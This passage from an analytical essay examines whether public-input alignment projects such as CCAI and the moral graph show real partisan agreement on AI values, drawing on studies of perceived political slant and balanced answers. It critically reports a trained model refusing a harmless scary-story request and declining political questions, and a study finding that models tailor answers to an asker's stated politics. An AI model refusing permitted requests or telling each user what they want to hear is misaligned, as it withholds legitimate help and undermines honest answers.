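This sequence assumes the answer participants are supposed to give, because GPT-4 had to say what the person learned without first judging whether they had learned anything. For the story about the believer in discipline who discovers astronomy, it wrote that discipline and curiosity were both about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity could be the more powerful driver.

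The opposite story is easy to write. The narrator used to chase every new interest, and then a friend persuaded them to practice the guitar for an hour every morning. After a dull month, they began to hear things in music that they had never noticed, and they concluded that curiosity hadn't taken them far without discipline. A participant who read only this version might well say that the narrator had become wiser.

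Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote. About 70 percent of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. But in a good deliberation someone would also argue for discipline, and these stories give only the case for leaving it behind. The researchers designed them this way so that participants would judge a specific kind of change, in which the new value clarifies or balances the old one. That is a fair reason, but hearing only one side makes a yes vote hard to interpret.

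The researchers call the method's susceptibility to model bias an obvious drawback. GPT-4 might write more convincing stories about moving from religious obedience to personal conscience than about moving the other way. If so, the graph would be biased toward values that GPT-4 can defend more easily, and Republicans and Democrats might agree with a story because it was well told.

The designers suggest that real accounts from participants' interviews could eventually replace the invented stories. The published interview contains one such account, from a participant who went from being pro-choice to opposing abortion and described the change as growing more mature in faith. The chatbot summed this up as a "process of maturation and reflection", which leaves out the direction of the change. The full story would have been an interesting test for Democrats, as some of GPT-4's stories may have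 been for Republicans.

### Tests with different designers

*Reversed stories* are the most direct test of the moral graph. Researchers would choose some of its arrows and have a model write equally persuasive stories in both directions. A random half of each party would read the original, and the other half would read the reverse. Two values can't each be wiser than the other in the same context, because the graph defines moving to a wiser value as no longer needing the old one. If 85 percent of readers say the person became wiser in the original and 15 percent say so in the reverse, people are judging the values. If 85 and 80 percent say so, the stories are producing most of the votes.

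Such a test is practical if it covers only the most important arrows, such as those leading to "Informed Autonomy", a winning value in the abortion scenario. Distinguishing 85 percent from 70 percent takes about 120 readers for each version. Testing ten arrows in both directions with readers from both parties would therefore take about 4,800 judgments, or 1,600 people reading three stories each. The test would also show whether one party is more easily persuaded by stories that lead away from its own values.

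*A second team's seeds and prompts* would test the designers' influence more broadly. For CCAI, the team should run the vote once with its own seeds and moderators and once with the original setup. Repeating the original setup would show how much the results vary by chance, since even two votes with the same seeds would differ somewhat. If changing the seeds and moderators altered the list of winning ideas no more than repeating the vote did, critics would have little basis for saying that the designers set CCAI's agenda. For the moral graph, the team would write new instructions for the interviewer and compare the cards that similar first messages lead to under the old and new instructions. This would show, for instance, how often an opponent of abortion ends up with a card about the child under each set.

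Neither team reports running these tests, though Huang and colleagues recommend that future work examine how much their methodological choices affected the results. The closest thing to a replication is the Polis discussion in which Klingefjord and colleagues put CCAI's question to new people. They reused CCAI's seed statements, so the discussion can't show whether different seeds would have changed the results, but the published voting report could show whether new participants vote the same way on the same statements.

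Another team could build on the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, a later project in which groups write guidelines for AI. The code is open source, and the organization invites others to experiment with it. Participants in the project pointed out needs that expert panels were unlikely to find, such as putting legal counsel ahead of parole officers. That finding is also a reason to leave the agenda as open as possible.

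Publishing everything removed would let outsiders check the designers' decisions without running a new experiment. They could start with the uncleaned CCAI data, which the organizers published. Republican and Democratic readers could separately sort the rejected submissions into spam, duplicates and genuine proposals, and any rule that either group considered genuine could then go to a vote. For the moral graph, the most useful material would be each participant's draft card before merging, alongside the card that replaced it. New participants could go through the same interview and choose between their own draft and the merged card without knowing which was which.

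## Checking whether people who share a principle agree on what it requires

Republicans and Democrats who voted for the same rule in CCAI might have had different conduct in mind. They could both support a rule about fairness, for example, but disagree about what is fair. This would still be possible even if a second team reran CCAI with its own seed statements and moderators and also ended up with rules about honesty, fairness and avoiding harm, though critics could then no longer say that the designers had produced the agreement.

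### General principles and hard cases in 1960

Political scientists studied this problem long before AI value elicitation existed. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested a claim common among theorists of the time, that a democracy needs citizens who agree on its basic principles. They sampled a random 1 percent of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. This choice favored the theorists' claim, because well-educated registered voters seemed especially likely to agree on democratic principles.

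Interviewers asked about five general statements, including "Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy" and "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions." They also asked about ten statements that applied such principles to particular cases. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent of voters agreed with the general statements, but agreement didn't reach 90 percent on any of the specific ones.

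The 90 percent standard is stricter than CCAI's cut-off of about 85 percent, but six of the ten specific statements would have failed either one, because opinion in both towns was closer to an even split than to unanimity. Voters were divided on whether someone should be allowed to give a speech against churches and religion, and on whether only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum. On one question, most voters agreed on an answer that contradicted the principle. Even among the better educated, 76 percent in Ann Arbor and 82 percent in Tallahassee wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-funded projects.

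Prothro and Grigg considered the objection that their specific statements might not follow from the general ones. They replied that if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, then those people should have a vote on tax-funded projects. The logic is sound, but few people mean a general statement to hold without exceptions. Someone who believes in keeping promises can still break a lunch date to take a child to the hospital. Such exceptions can explain why voters seem inconsistent, but they also make agreement on a principle less informative, because supporting it doesn't reveal which exceptions each person has in mind.

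Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, disputed both the theory and the evidence in this study and in a similar one by the political scientist Herbert McClosky. The questions have at least two weaknesses. Agreeing was the democratic answer to all five general statements but to only four of the ten specific ones, so a tendency to agree with any statement would have raised measured support for democracy on the general statements and lowered it on the specific ones. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, because voters also split on three of those four specific statements. Another weakness is the choice of cases, since a researcher who picks only hard cases can make agreement on almost any principle seem empty. Three of the ten specific statements were about Communists, at the height of the Cold War, whereas nearly everyone would have defended a speech in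 favor of wider roads.

Party made a negligible difference to the answers, while education made a large one. This may not hold now, because the parties were less divided by ideology in 1960 than they are today. But the result means that disagreement about how to apply a principle need not be partisan. If Republicans and Democrats both split 60 to 40 on what fairness requires, the parties would not differ, but a developer would still not know what most people wanted.

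### What the Public constitution rules out

One way to judge how much people have agreed to is to ask what a principle rules out and whether anybody wants to do that. The principles in CCAI's Public constitution vary widely:

| What the principle rules out | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | The response with "the most good qualities", or the one that is "most worthwhile" or "most acceptable" |
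| Things hardly anybody defends | Endorsing torture or slavery, bullying, sexual harassment, helping with scams |
| Recognizable conduct that some people do defend | Hiding that the user is talking to an AI, guessing what an unclear question means instead of asking |
| Conduct that people identify differently | Bias, harm, misinformation, extreme beliefs, harmful ideologies |

Nobody could sensibly vote against good qualities, so agreement about them is no evidence of shared values. The principle that an AI should identify itself as an AI is easier to oppose, because some people enjoy chatbots that stay in character as a human friend. If majorities in both parties still supported the principle, that would be evidence of shared values.

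The principles in the last row use words from political arguments, and people can apply them in opposite ways. One favors the response that is "least likely to cause harm to the user or anyone else." Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get abortion pills where they are legal. The chatbot could explain how to get a prescription and which symptoms need a doctor, or it could decline to help her get the pills and tell her about organizations that support women through pregnancy.

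A voter who counts the unborn child as "anyone else" will judge the second reply less harmful, while a voter who doesn't will prefer the first, because refusing could delay the pregnant woman's care or send her to an unsafe source. Both are following the principle sincerely. The chatbot has to give one reply or the other, and rereading the principle won't settle which.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of each party supports the principle. If the parties were the opinion groups, its group-aware consensus score would be 0.81, well above CCAI's cut-off. Now suppose that 80 percent of Democrats but only 25 percent of Republicans prefer the first reply, and everyone else prefers the second. The first reply would score 0.20 and the second 0.15. Comparing how members of each party rate actual answers would show how often they support the same principle but prefer different replies.

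The trained model sometimes applied principles in unexpected ways. The Public constitution favors the response that is "least scary", and when Huang and colleagues asked the Public model for a very scary story about death, it declined, while the Standard model began a story about a girl alone in her house. The principle evidently affected the model's behavior, but the people who voted for it may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't menace its users and had no objection to scary stories.

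The Public model is also inconsistent in how it applies "objective." It answered no when asked whether the moon landing was faked, and explained why. When asked whether climate change is real, it replied that it doesn't make such judgments, then reported an overwhelming scientific consensus and left the truth to "human scientists and citizens." Huang and colleagues present both replies as signs of objectivity. But stating a conclusion and reporting a consensus while declining to endorse it are different policies, and supporters of an "objective" chatbot could reasonably want either.

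### Principles that conflict

Huang and colleagues warn that people who agree on a principle may disagree on how to implement it. They also acknowledge that they included each principle independently and left the model to make trade-offs when principles conflict. They say that in practice these choices "will need much more human input and care."

Conflicts between principles are easy to find. One principle favors going along with a user's questions "without filter", while another rules out responses that give advice on unlawful acts. The two lead to different replies if someone asks how to grow marijuana in a state that bans it. A voter can support both without revealing which should take priority.

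The grader model compares replies by one principle at a time, so the balance presumably depends on how many principles favor each side and how often training uses them, and nobody voted on that balance. Huang and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight, even though they thought some probably mattered more to people than others.

This is a serious gap for a claim about political parties, since parties often disagree about priorities even when they share values. Most people want both privacy and protection from crime, but they disagree about how much of one to give up for the other. CCAI included a few seed statements about priorities, such as the opposing pair on the common good and individual liberty, but these did not win consensus. The remaining agreement was mostly about things that are good when they don't require giving up anything else.

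### What people mean by truthful and unbiased

People who write their own instructions for an AI sometimes explain what they mean by a principle, which a vote on a ready-made one can't show. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed 1,500 such texts from PRISM, one of the datasets in which Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings. The participants, English speakers in 75 countries, wrote two to five sentences on how an AI should always behave. A researcher then sorted their requests using an adapted list of human values.

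Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23 percent. These figures aren't comparable with CCAI's, because they count people who raised a value unprompted in a text averaging 40 words. Nobody in the sample asked for an untruthful AI, so a vote on truthfulness would probably have been close to unanimous.

Most of the people who asked for truthfulness used only words like "factual" or "accurate". Those who were more specific wanted different things. Some wanted an AI to present all sides so they could form their own opinions. Others wanted it to rely on reputable sources or expert consensus, and a smaller group wanted peer-reviewed science or fact-checking. Still others wanted the truth even when it was unpopular and saw political correctness or censorship as an obstacle to it.

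These instructions lead to the same answer on most questions, such as what the capital of Peru is, but to different answers on questions where some people distrust the experts. When asked whether a vaccine is safe, a chatbot that follows the expert consensus may give an answer that someone looking for suppressed truths considers dishonest.

About 18 percent of participants didn't want an AI to push opinions or be biased, but those who named a bias also disagreed. Some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one. If a developer corrected for the "eurocentric" viewpoint, the second group might think the AI had become "woke/liberal". Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also mention an international project in which participants agreed that accessibility matters in AI for education. Nigerian participants took accessibility to mean the quality of the output, while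 Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalization.

Participants openly disagreed about guardrails, the limits that stop an AI from producing certain content. Of the eleven percent who mentioned them, about two thirds wanted them and nearly a quarter rejected them, often as censorship. Others supported guardrails but wanted users to be able to override them after a warning. People also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which a vote on a one-line rule can't capture.

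This study is good evidence that people attach different meanings to the same word, but weaker evidence of how common each meaning is. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale give no count for the different ideas of truth, and most people's answers were too short to classify. Two human coders coding the same sample agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study's sample is also international, so the differences it found may be larger than those among Americans.

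### Which principles match people's choices

*C3AI* compared principles with people's choices between actual answers. The study collected 1,800 conversations in which a person had chosen one of two replies. For each conversation, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, was given each of 185 principles in turn and picked the reply that best fit it. This produced 333,000 comparisons between a person's choice and the model's choice under a principle.

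On average, the principles matched people's choices 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Principles about what a reply should do matched somewhat more often than those about what it should avoid, and principles about behavior matched slightly more often than those about character traits. Of the six clusters of principles, the one on ethics, freedoms and rights matched most often, and the one on neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity matched least often. The latter cluster came mostly from Anthropic's constitution and includes rules such as avoiding medical advice, so its low match rate doesn't show that the public's rules about political bias match people's choices poorly.

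When people wanted helpful answers, the most successful principle was "Choose the response that provides the better answer", with a match of 68.5 percent. This principle includes no standard for what makes an answer better. It probably did well because it let the grader model use everything it had learned about the kind of answer people like.

A principle that rules out nothing can still affect training, because the grader decides how to apply it. Republicans and Democrats who vote for "the most good qualities" are in effect agreeing to let a language model decide which qualities are good. They probably don't realize this, and they might not agree to it if asked directly.

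Broad principles also seem to be poor instructions for models. *C3AI* used Llama-3-8B to compare a model's replies before and after training on Anthropic's constitution. Llama-3-8B preferred the trained model's replies about 63 percent of the time on being nonthreatening, but only 29 percent of the time on universal equality. The paper suggests that models handle clear rules about actions better than abstract ideals.

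None of this directly measures whether people who share a principle agree on how to apply it, since the people in these conversations never saw the principles. A low match might mean that they cared about something else, or that a small model misunderstood the principle. A stronger grader would probably do better. Still, if 57.8 percent is typical, knowing which principles people support doesn't help much in inferring which answers they want.

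### Whether values cards are more specific

Klingefjord and colleagues accept most of this criticism of general principles and offer their values cards as the solution. Besides the "honesty" cards about evidence and about being misunderstood, they give a third about speaking authentically, which includes noticing bodily sensations of openness or constriction. A person can endorse the evidence card but not this one, so a vote on either is more informative than a vote on "The AI should be honest."

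The comparison with CCAI is less reliable. It lists six comments that CCAI supposedly surfaced as shared values, but participants rejected one of them, "The AI should not give advice", and the contested seed statement about rectifying historical injustices also failed. Only one comment, about remaining unbiased and sticking to proven facts, clearly contributed to a principle.

Klingefjord and colleagues also use a conversation about a boy who doesn't want to take Ritalin to illustrate how hard CCAI's principles are to apply. But the two principles in the example, on medical advice and on "life, liberty, and personal security", come from Anthropic's Standard constitution, and the one on medical advice isn't vague. The complaint would have been fair if they had used the Public constitution's principle about good qualities, which they quote elsewhere.

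The cards should be tested the same way as the principles, by asking whether two incompatible replies could both satisfy them. One criterion from the abortion interviews is whether ChatGPT can help the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A conservative might picture her pastor, and a progressive an aunt who had an abortion at the same age. A reply that sent her to either would fit the criterion, but she might get very different advice.

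Another criterion, encouraging her to make her own choice without imposing an agenda, is more specific. It takes a disputed position because it rules out telling her that abortion is wrong, which some participants wanted ChatGPT to do. Majority support for this criterion in both parties would therefore be impressive.

The researchers' evidence that the cards apply widely also makes it harder to claim that they are specific. Participants picked cards written for other scenarios as often as cards written for their own, at a rate of about 38 percent. If a card written for a parent struggling with homework seems just as wise for a girl considering an abortion, it can't depend much on the details of either situation.

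That could mean the value is general, since helping someone think clearly is useful in both cases and a good value should apply to more than one problem. It could also mean the value has little content, if people picked whatever sounded nice. Participants left more than 60 percent of the cards unpicked, but picking two or three at random from each screen would have produced similar figures.

The equal percentages also don't show that a typical parenting card suits the abortion question, because each participant saw only the six cards most similar to their own, out of the 12 most popular and the 12 newest.

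Researchers could test whether a card is general or merely empty by asking people who endorsed it which of two replies follows it better. A second group would do the same for a CCAI principle they had endorsed on the same subject. Suppose 90 percent choose the same reply for the card but only 60 percent do for the principle. Two randomly chosen supporters of the card would then agree 82 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the principle. That result would support the claim that the cards are specific. If the figures were similar, the cards' extra detail would not have made the agreement any more definite.

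### What agreement on a principle can still do

Abstract agreement can still be useful. Even a principle against something nobody defends, such as bullying or fraud, can exclude replies that a model might otherwise give, because language models learn from text that contains plenty of both. A developer who follows such principles can be fairly confident of pleasing both parties. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues also compared ambiguous and clear statements in two public discussions and found that ambiguity didn't reliably win votes.

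People may also act on a general principle even when their stated opinion about a specific case contradicts it. In Tallahassee, 42 percent of voters told Prothro and Grigg that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for mayor a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to stop him. Prothro and Grigg attribute this to apathy and habit more than to belief in democracy. But a shared principle at least gives the losing side something to appeal to, and few Americans today would openly argue that Black people should be barred from running for mayor.

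People sometimes don't disagree about a hard case until someone raises it. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models with judges, who must apply general rules to situations that nobody foresaw. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people who make rules for the future don't know what facts will arise and haven't fully decided what they want. Two voters may therefore really agree on avoiding harm and have no hidden disagreement about what it requires in a particular case, because neither has thought about that case yet.

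Courts make general rules more definite by deciding cases and giving reasons. In Caputo's account, the reasons for one decision help later judges work out how far it extends. A developer could similarly publish each principle with several sample replies and explain why each one does or doesn't comply. Voters who wanted an "unbiased" chatbot would then see how it would answer a question about climate change, and why, before deciding whether to support the principle. Huang and colleagues suggest related steps, such as showing participants examples of a model's behavior and having them judge particular cases.

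Support for some principles would probably fall, but people who disagree about principles can also turn out to agree about cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo draws on, calls these "incompletely theorized agreements", meaning that people accept the same outcome without sharing a theory of why it is right. A Republican and a Democrat might both want ChatGPT to suggest that the girl talk to a counselor. The Republican may hope that the counselor will change her mind, and the Democrat may hope that she will be able to think without pressure.

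## Checking the agreement where party is recorded

A Republican and a Democrat may want the same answer from a chatbot even if they would defend it differently. To find out whether they do, researchers have to show both the same answers and record their party. CCAI's organizers never asked about party, and the Meaning Alignment Institute didn't publish its votes by party. Several later studies come closer, but most of them ask whether an answer is politically fair. Fairness is only one of the things people want from a chatbot, though an important one, since impartiality was among the most popular ideas in CCAI.

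### How each party rated the slant of AI answers

The largest of these studies is by Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth, who also built the program that answers surveys by itself. They put 30 political questions, such as whether the US should keep the death penalty, to 24 language models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Raters compared two anonymized answers at a time and said which was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and in which direction (Grimmer, in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*).

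Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, or 18 each. The study is large enough to compare the parties, with about 6,000 evaluations per question. The average CCAI statement received about 139 votes.

On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought that nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger left slant than Democrats did. They saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Raters thought OpenAI's o3 leaned toward the Democrats on 27 questions and had no slant on the other three. They saw no slant in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 21 questions, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

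The Democrats' ratings are the most informative because Democrats said the answers favored their own side. People with strong views tend to think even-handed news coverage is biased against them, so one might have expected partisan Democrats to call these answers neutral, or even conservative. The parties evidently have similar ideas of what a left-leaning answer looks like, which is some evidence that they mean the same thing by "slanted".

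Republicans and Democrats may still disagree about where neutral is. If a Republican's idea of a balanced answer is a little to the right of a Democrat's, both will say o3 leans left, but they will disagree about an answer that falls between their ideas of balance. Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later round of ratings, from late summer 2025, that fits this pattern. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of five major models, and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in only three of them.

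People can also notice a slant without objecting to it. A Democrat, for example, could think that an answer leans left and be pleased. But when people rated the quality of answers in the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher than slanted ones. Members of each party rated answers that favored their side higher than other people did, but still preferred the unslanted ones.

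This would be strong evidence of agreement on impartiality if both parties considered the same answers unslanted. Hall does not specify how the researchers sorted the answers. If they used each rater's own judgment, the result shows only that people think well of answers they consider unslanted. Some raters may have called an answer unslanted because they liked it.

The researchers' other experiment largely avoids this problem because they changed the answers by prompting the models to take a neutral stance. The models then used more words like "balance" and "complex". On the death penalty, the answer from one of Google's models included strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Raters found the neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, and were more likely to trust them. According to the Polarization Research Lab, the perceived left-wing slant fell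 particularly among Republicans. But overall satisfaction could rise even if Democrats became slightly less satisfied, as long as Republicans became much more satisfied.

Most of the questions are about values more than facts, so the ratings don't show whether the parties would agree on an answer about vaccines. Hall told Harrison that people might perceive even a plain statement of facts as biased.

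CCAI relied on a grader model to decide which of two replies was less biased, but Hall reports that language models' ratings of political slant often diverge from Americans' ratings. Even if Republicans and Democrats agreed perfectly about which replies were fair, training with the grader could have taught the chatbot to give different ones.

### Whether both sides accept a balanced answer

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured what each side gains and loses when a chatbot is neutral. They tested "maximum equal approval", the standard proposed by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, on 20 disputed American issues. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some politically charged, and generated eight answers to each. Five were the default answers of different models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one for each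 side, and a balanced one with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue without knowing which model had written it. The researchers converted their responses to "I approve of this AI response" into scores from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree". A score of 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree". These are the averages for GPT's answers across all 20 issues:

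| Type of answer | Score from the conservative side | Score from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answers scored 0.08 higher than GPT's default answers among conservatives and only 0.03 lower among liberals. On each side, they also scored only 0.06 lower than an answer that argued that side's case. This is better evidence of agreement than a vote for "unbiased", because the participants were judging actual answers.

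Their fairness ratings are less encouraging. Agreement with "This AI response is fair" was at most 2 percent lower for balanced answers than for answers on the participant's own side. Stray and colleagues present this as a sign that answers can be balanced with little loss in ratings. But it also means participants considered one-sided answers in their favor at least as fair as balanced ones. Republicans and Democrats could therefore both vote for a "fair" chatbot even though each group would be happy with one that took its side.

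The scores also don't show how many people approved. An average of 0.68 could mean that 36 percent of people approve strongly and everyone else is neutral, or that 91 percent approve mildly and the rest strongly disapprove. A more useful measure combines all seven questions participants answered about each response. On this measure, balanced answers averaged 0.75 or more in 42 percent of cases and 0.25 or less in only 4 percent, so few people disliked them, but fewer than half clearly liked them. The data are public, so anyone could count how many people on each side approved of each answer.

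The two sides in this study are positions on an issue, not parties. That probably makes the result stronger, because each party contains people from both sides. Suppose 80 percent of Democrats and 30 percent of Republicans take the liberal side of an issue, and liberals approve of an answer by 10 points more than conservatives do. If approval depends only on a person's position, the gap between the parties is just 5 points.

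Party could also matter in itself. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. A Republican who thinks this might rate any ChatGPT answer lower, including a balanced one.

Balanced answers did worse on some of the 20 issues than they did on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one on their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 percent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute the lower approval to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant who read a balanced answer about private schooling wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

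For these participants, impartiality is the wrong standard on some questions. The Christian participant in the moral graph interview, who wanted ChatGPT to tell the girl not to have an abortion, would presumably agree. So abortion, the issue behind the Meaning Alignment Institute's main claim, is also one where many conservatives dislike a balanced answer. But Stray and colleagues defined the sides by whether people thought abortion should be legal, and people may want a different kind of answer when a girl asks for advice. Even on abortion, at least one of the eight types of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

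### Whether impartiality means silence

A chatbot can also avoid taking sides by refusing to talk about politics, and CCAI's test of political opinions suggests that the Public model did this more often than the Standard model. On OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions, the Public model scored 2 to 3 points lower than the Standard model at representing each political group's opinions, but it was no closer to one side. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more refusals.

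The test can't show whether the Public model had become fairer or just answered fewer questions. No group lost much more than any other, which could be a sign of impartiality, but a model that refused every question would also resemble all the groups about equally badly.

CCAI's participants rejected the statement that AI should not give advice, and they supported a statement about political balance under which AI should give information reflecting both sides. A model can't do that on a multiple-choice question with four opinions on gun laws, where it can only pick one or decline. Declining may be the most faithful way to follow the participants' rules in such a test, but it is weak evidence of how the model would answer an open question.

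Huang and colleagues also compared the two models' answers to open questions. The Public model was more likely than the Standard model to answer questions that are controversial but can be settled by evidence. The researchers think its refusals on politics and its answers on science both come from the constitution's emphasis on objectivity. That is plausible, but it would mean that a vote for objectivity made the chatbot answer more questions on some subjects and fewer on others, and nobody asked the participants whether they wanted this.

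The studies with human raters suggest that most people don't think being impartial means refusing to answer. The neutral answers that raters liked discussed both sides at length. In written comments, some of Stray and colleagues' participants praised one-sided answers for engaging with a controversial topic instead of refusing. The researchers accept that refusing can be a form of neutrality, but point out that a neutral answer may not get the most approval possible.

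None of the eight types of answer that Stray and colleagues used was designed as a refusal, so a new study would have to add one. Suppose approval on both sides was 0.68 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the refusal. Each answer would be equally popular with both sides, but the refusal would not count as neutral by Stray and colleagues' standard, because both sides approve of the balanced answer more. Abortion might be an exception, because conservatives who object to hearing the other side's case could prefer a refusal. If liberals wanted the balanced answer and conservatives wanted the refusal, the two sides would disagree about what impartiality requires.

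Another weakness of questionnaires like OpinionQA is that a model's answers can change with the asker's stated politics. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Republicans and Democrats differ. When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican", the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

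The comparison between CCAI's two models is still fair, because both received the same prompts. But the scores measure how the models answer someone who hasn't stated their politics, and a Republican who mentions theirs might get quite different answers. A chatbot could satisfy both Republicans and Democrats by telling each group what it wants to hear. High approval from people in both parties rating their own conversations would then not be evidence of shared values. Hall's and Stray's studies avoid this problem because people from both sides rated answers to the same prompts.

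### Public-input studies since 2024

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public-input exercise for the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four possible answers to each and explaining their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time.

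This design is better than CCAI's for learning what people mean by a principle, because the participants judged answers. But OpenAI reports no comparison of Republicans and Democrats, so the 80 percent average could hide a gap between them. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. One would expect the parties to differ on at least the first of these.

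Only about a third of the participants lived in the US. If a third of those were independents and the rest were evenly split, there were about 110 from each party, and far fewer for any one prompt, so party labels would have revealed only large gaps between the parties. OpenAI also says that disagreements between participants matter and that no single default will satisfy everyone, and it hopes to study this.

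*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) did record party, and its American and German participants included 193 Republicans and 281 Democrats. That is roughly enough to detect a 10-point gap between the parties on a question that all 474 answered.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, asked more directly about the values people want. In March 2024 they surveyed 1,756 Americans, recruited to match the population by sex, age and party, and a similar number of Germans. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how important four goals were to them when choosing an AI service. The Americans' average ratings were 6.02 for accuracy, 5.65 for preventing harmful content, 5.54 for reducing bias, and 4.55 for promoting positive social values.

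Democrats and supporters of the German Greens, whom the researchers analyzed together, rated all four goals as more important than other people did. For reducing bias, the link with party was weaker in the US than in Germany. These results compare Democrats with everyone else, including independents, so they don't measure the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

The averages suggest wide support for accuracy and safety, and more doubt about a chatbot that promotes a vision of society. This would fit the idea that people agree most on the goals that commit them to the least. Ratings also depend on how a question is worded. The question about bias used the phrase "fairness and equity in treatment" for different groups of people, which is closer to preventing discrimination than to being neutral between parties. A Republican who wants an AI without a left-wing slant might not rate that goal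 highly.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked how important each goal was, so participants could rate them all as important without choosing between them. The Collective Dialogues project is still better evidence of agreement on what an AI should do. All its guidelines had over 72 percent support from Democrats, Republicans and independents. A new study could use OpenAI's method to have people from each party rank the same answers, then report the rankings by party, as Collective Dialogues did with support for its guidelines.

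### Opinions formed before the parties took sides

General polls about AI are a poor substitute for such a study. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that the parties were almost equally concerned about AI, at 50 and 51 percent, after a gap of about 15 points in earlier surveys. But people who are equally concerned may want different rules, since one may worry that chatbots will spread prejudice and another that they will censor conservatives.

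The polls are more useful as a warning that opinions can change quickly. While Pew's gap was closing, the 2026 Axios Harris poll found another opening over AI companies, with Republicans growing more trusting of them and Democrats more skeptical. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* also shows a divide, counting nearly 70 percent of Republicans in Congress as generally positive about AI and nearly 60 percent of Democrats as generally critical. Even so, some AI bills still pass almost unanimously.

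CCAI and the moral graph experiment both date from 2023. Someone who voted then for an unbiased chatbot probably didn't know what their party's leaders thought about it. In July 2025, the White House required AI from government contractors to be "ideologically neutral", as part of President Trump's campaign against "woke AI". A Democrat who supported the principle in 2023 might now hear it as a Republican demand and vote against it, even if they still want the same answers from a chatbot.

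The agreement of 2023 could have been real and still not have lasted. People with settled opinions would probably keep them after their party took a position, while people with non-attitudes would be more likely to follow their leaders. There is some evidence that messages about AI and party can change minds. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to believe that it was, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think party leaders help shape what their supporters want from AI, although a single survey can't show who influenced whom.

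Stray and colleagues tested models released after the White House order and found that participants on both sides still accepted answers that presented both cases. But the researchers did not tell participants which party wanted chatbots to answer this way.

Researchers could test whether the agreement survives a party cue by randomly dividing the members of each party into thirds. One third would read the principle "The AI should present both sides of a political dispute" on its own, another would also read that Republican leaders support it, and the last would read that Democratic leaders do. Suppose 85 percent of Democrats support the principle on its own. If 80 percent of those told that Republican leaders support it also agree, Democrats' opinion is fairly settled. If only 50 percent do, much of the original agreement depended on nobody having made the principle a party issue. Asking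 the same people to rate actual chatbot answers would show whether the cue had changed what they want from a chatbot or only how they respond to the wording of the principle.

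## What the consensus can support in idealizing human values

A developer who trained a chatbot on what people wanted in 2023 can ask them again and train another. Idealizing values is harder to reverse, because a powerful AI may act on what people would want after better reflection before anyone has done the reflecting. Proposals to idealize values work best if the idealized wishes of very different people agree. A finding that Republicans and Democrats already agree on how to advise a girl considering an abortion looks like an encouraging sign that their idealized wishes would agree too.

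### Acting where idealized wishes agree

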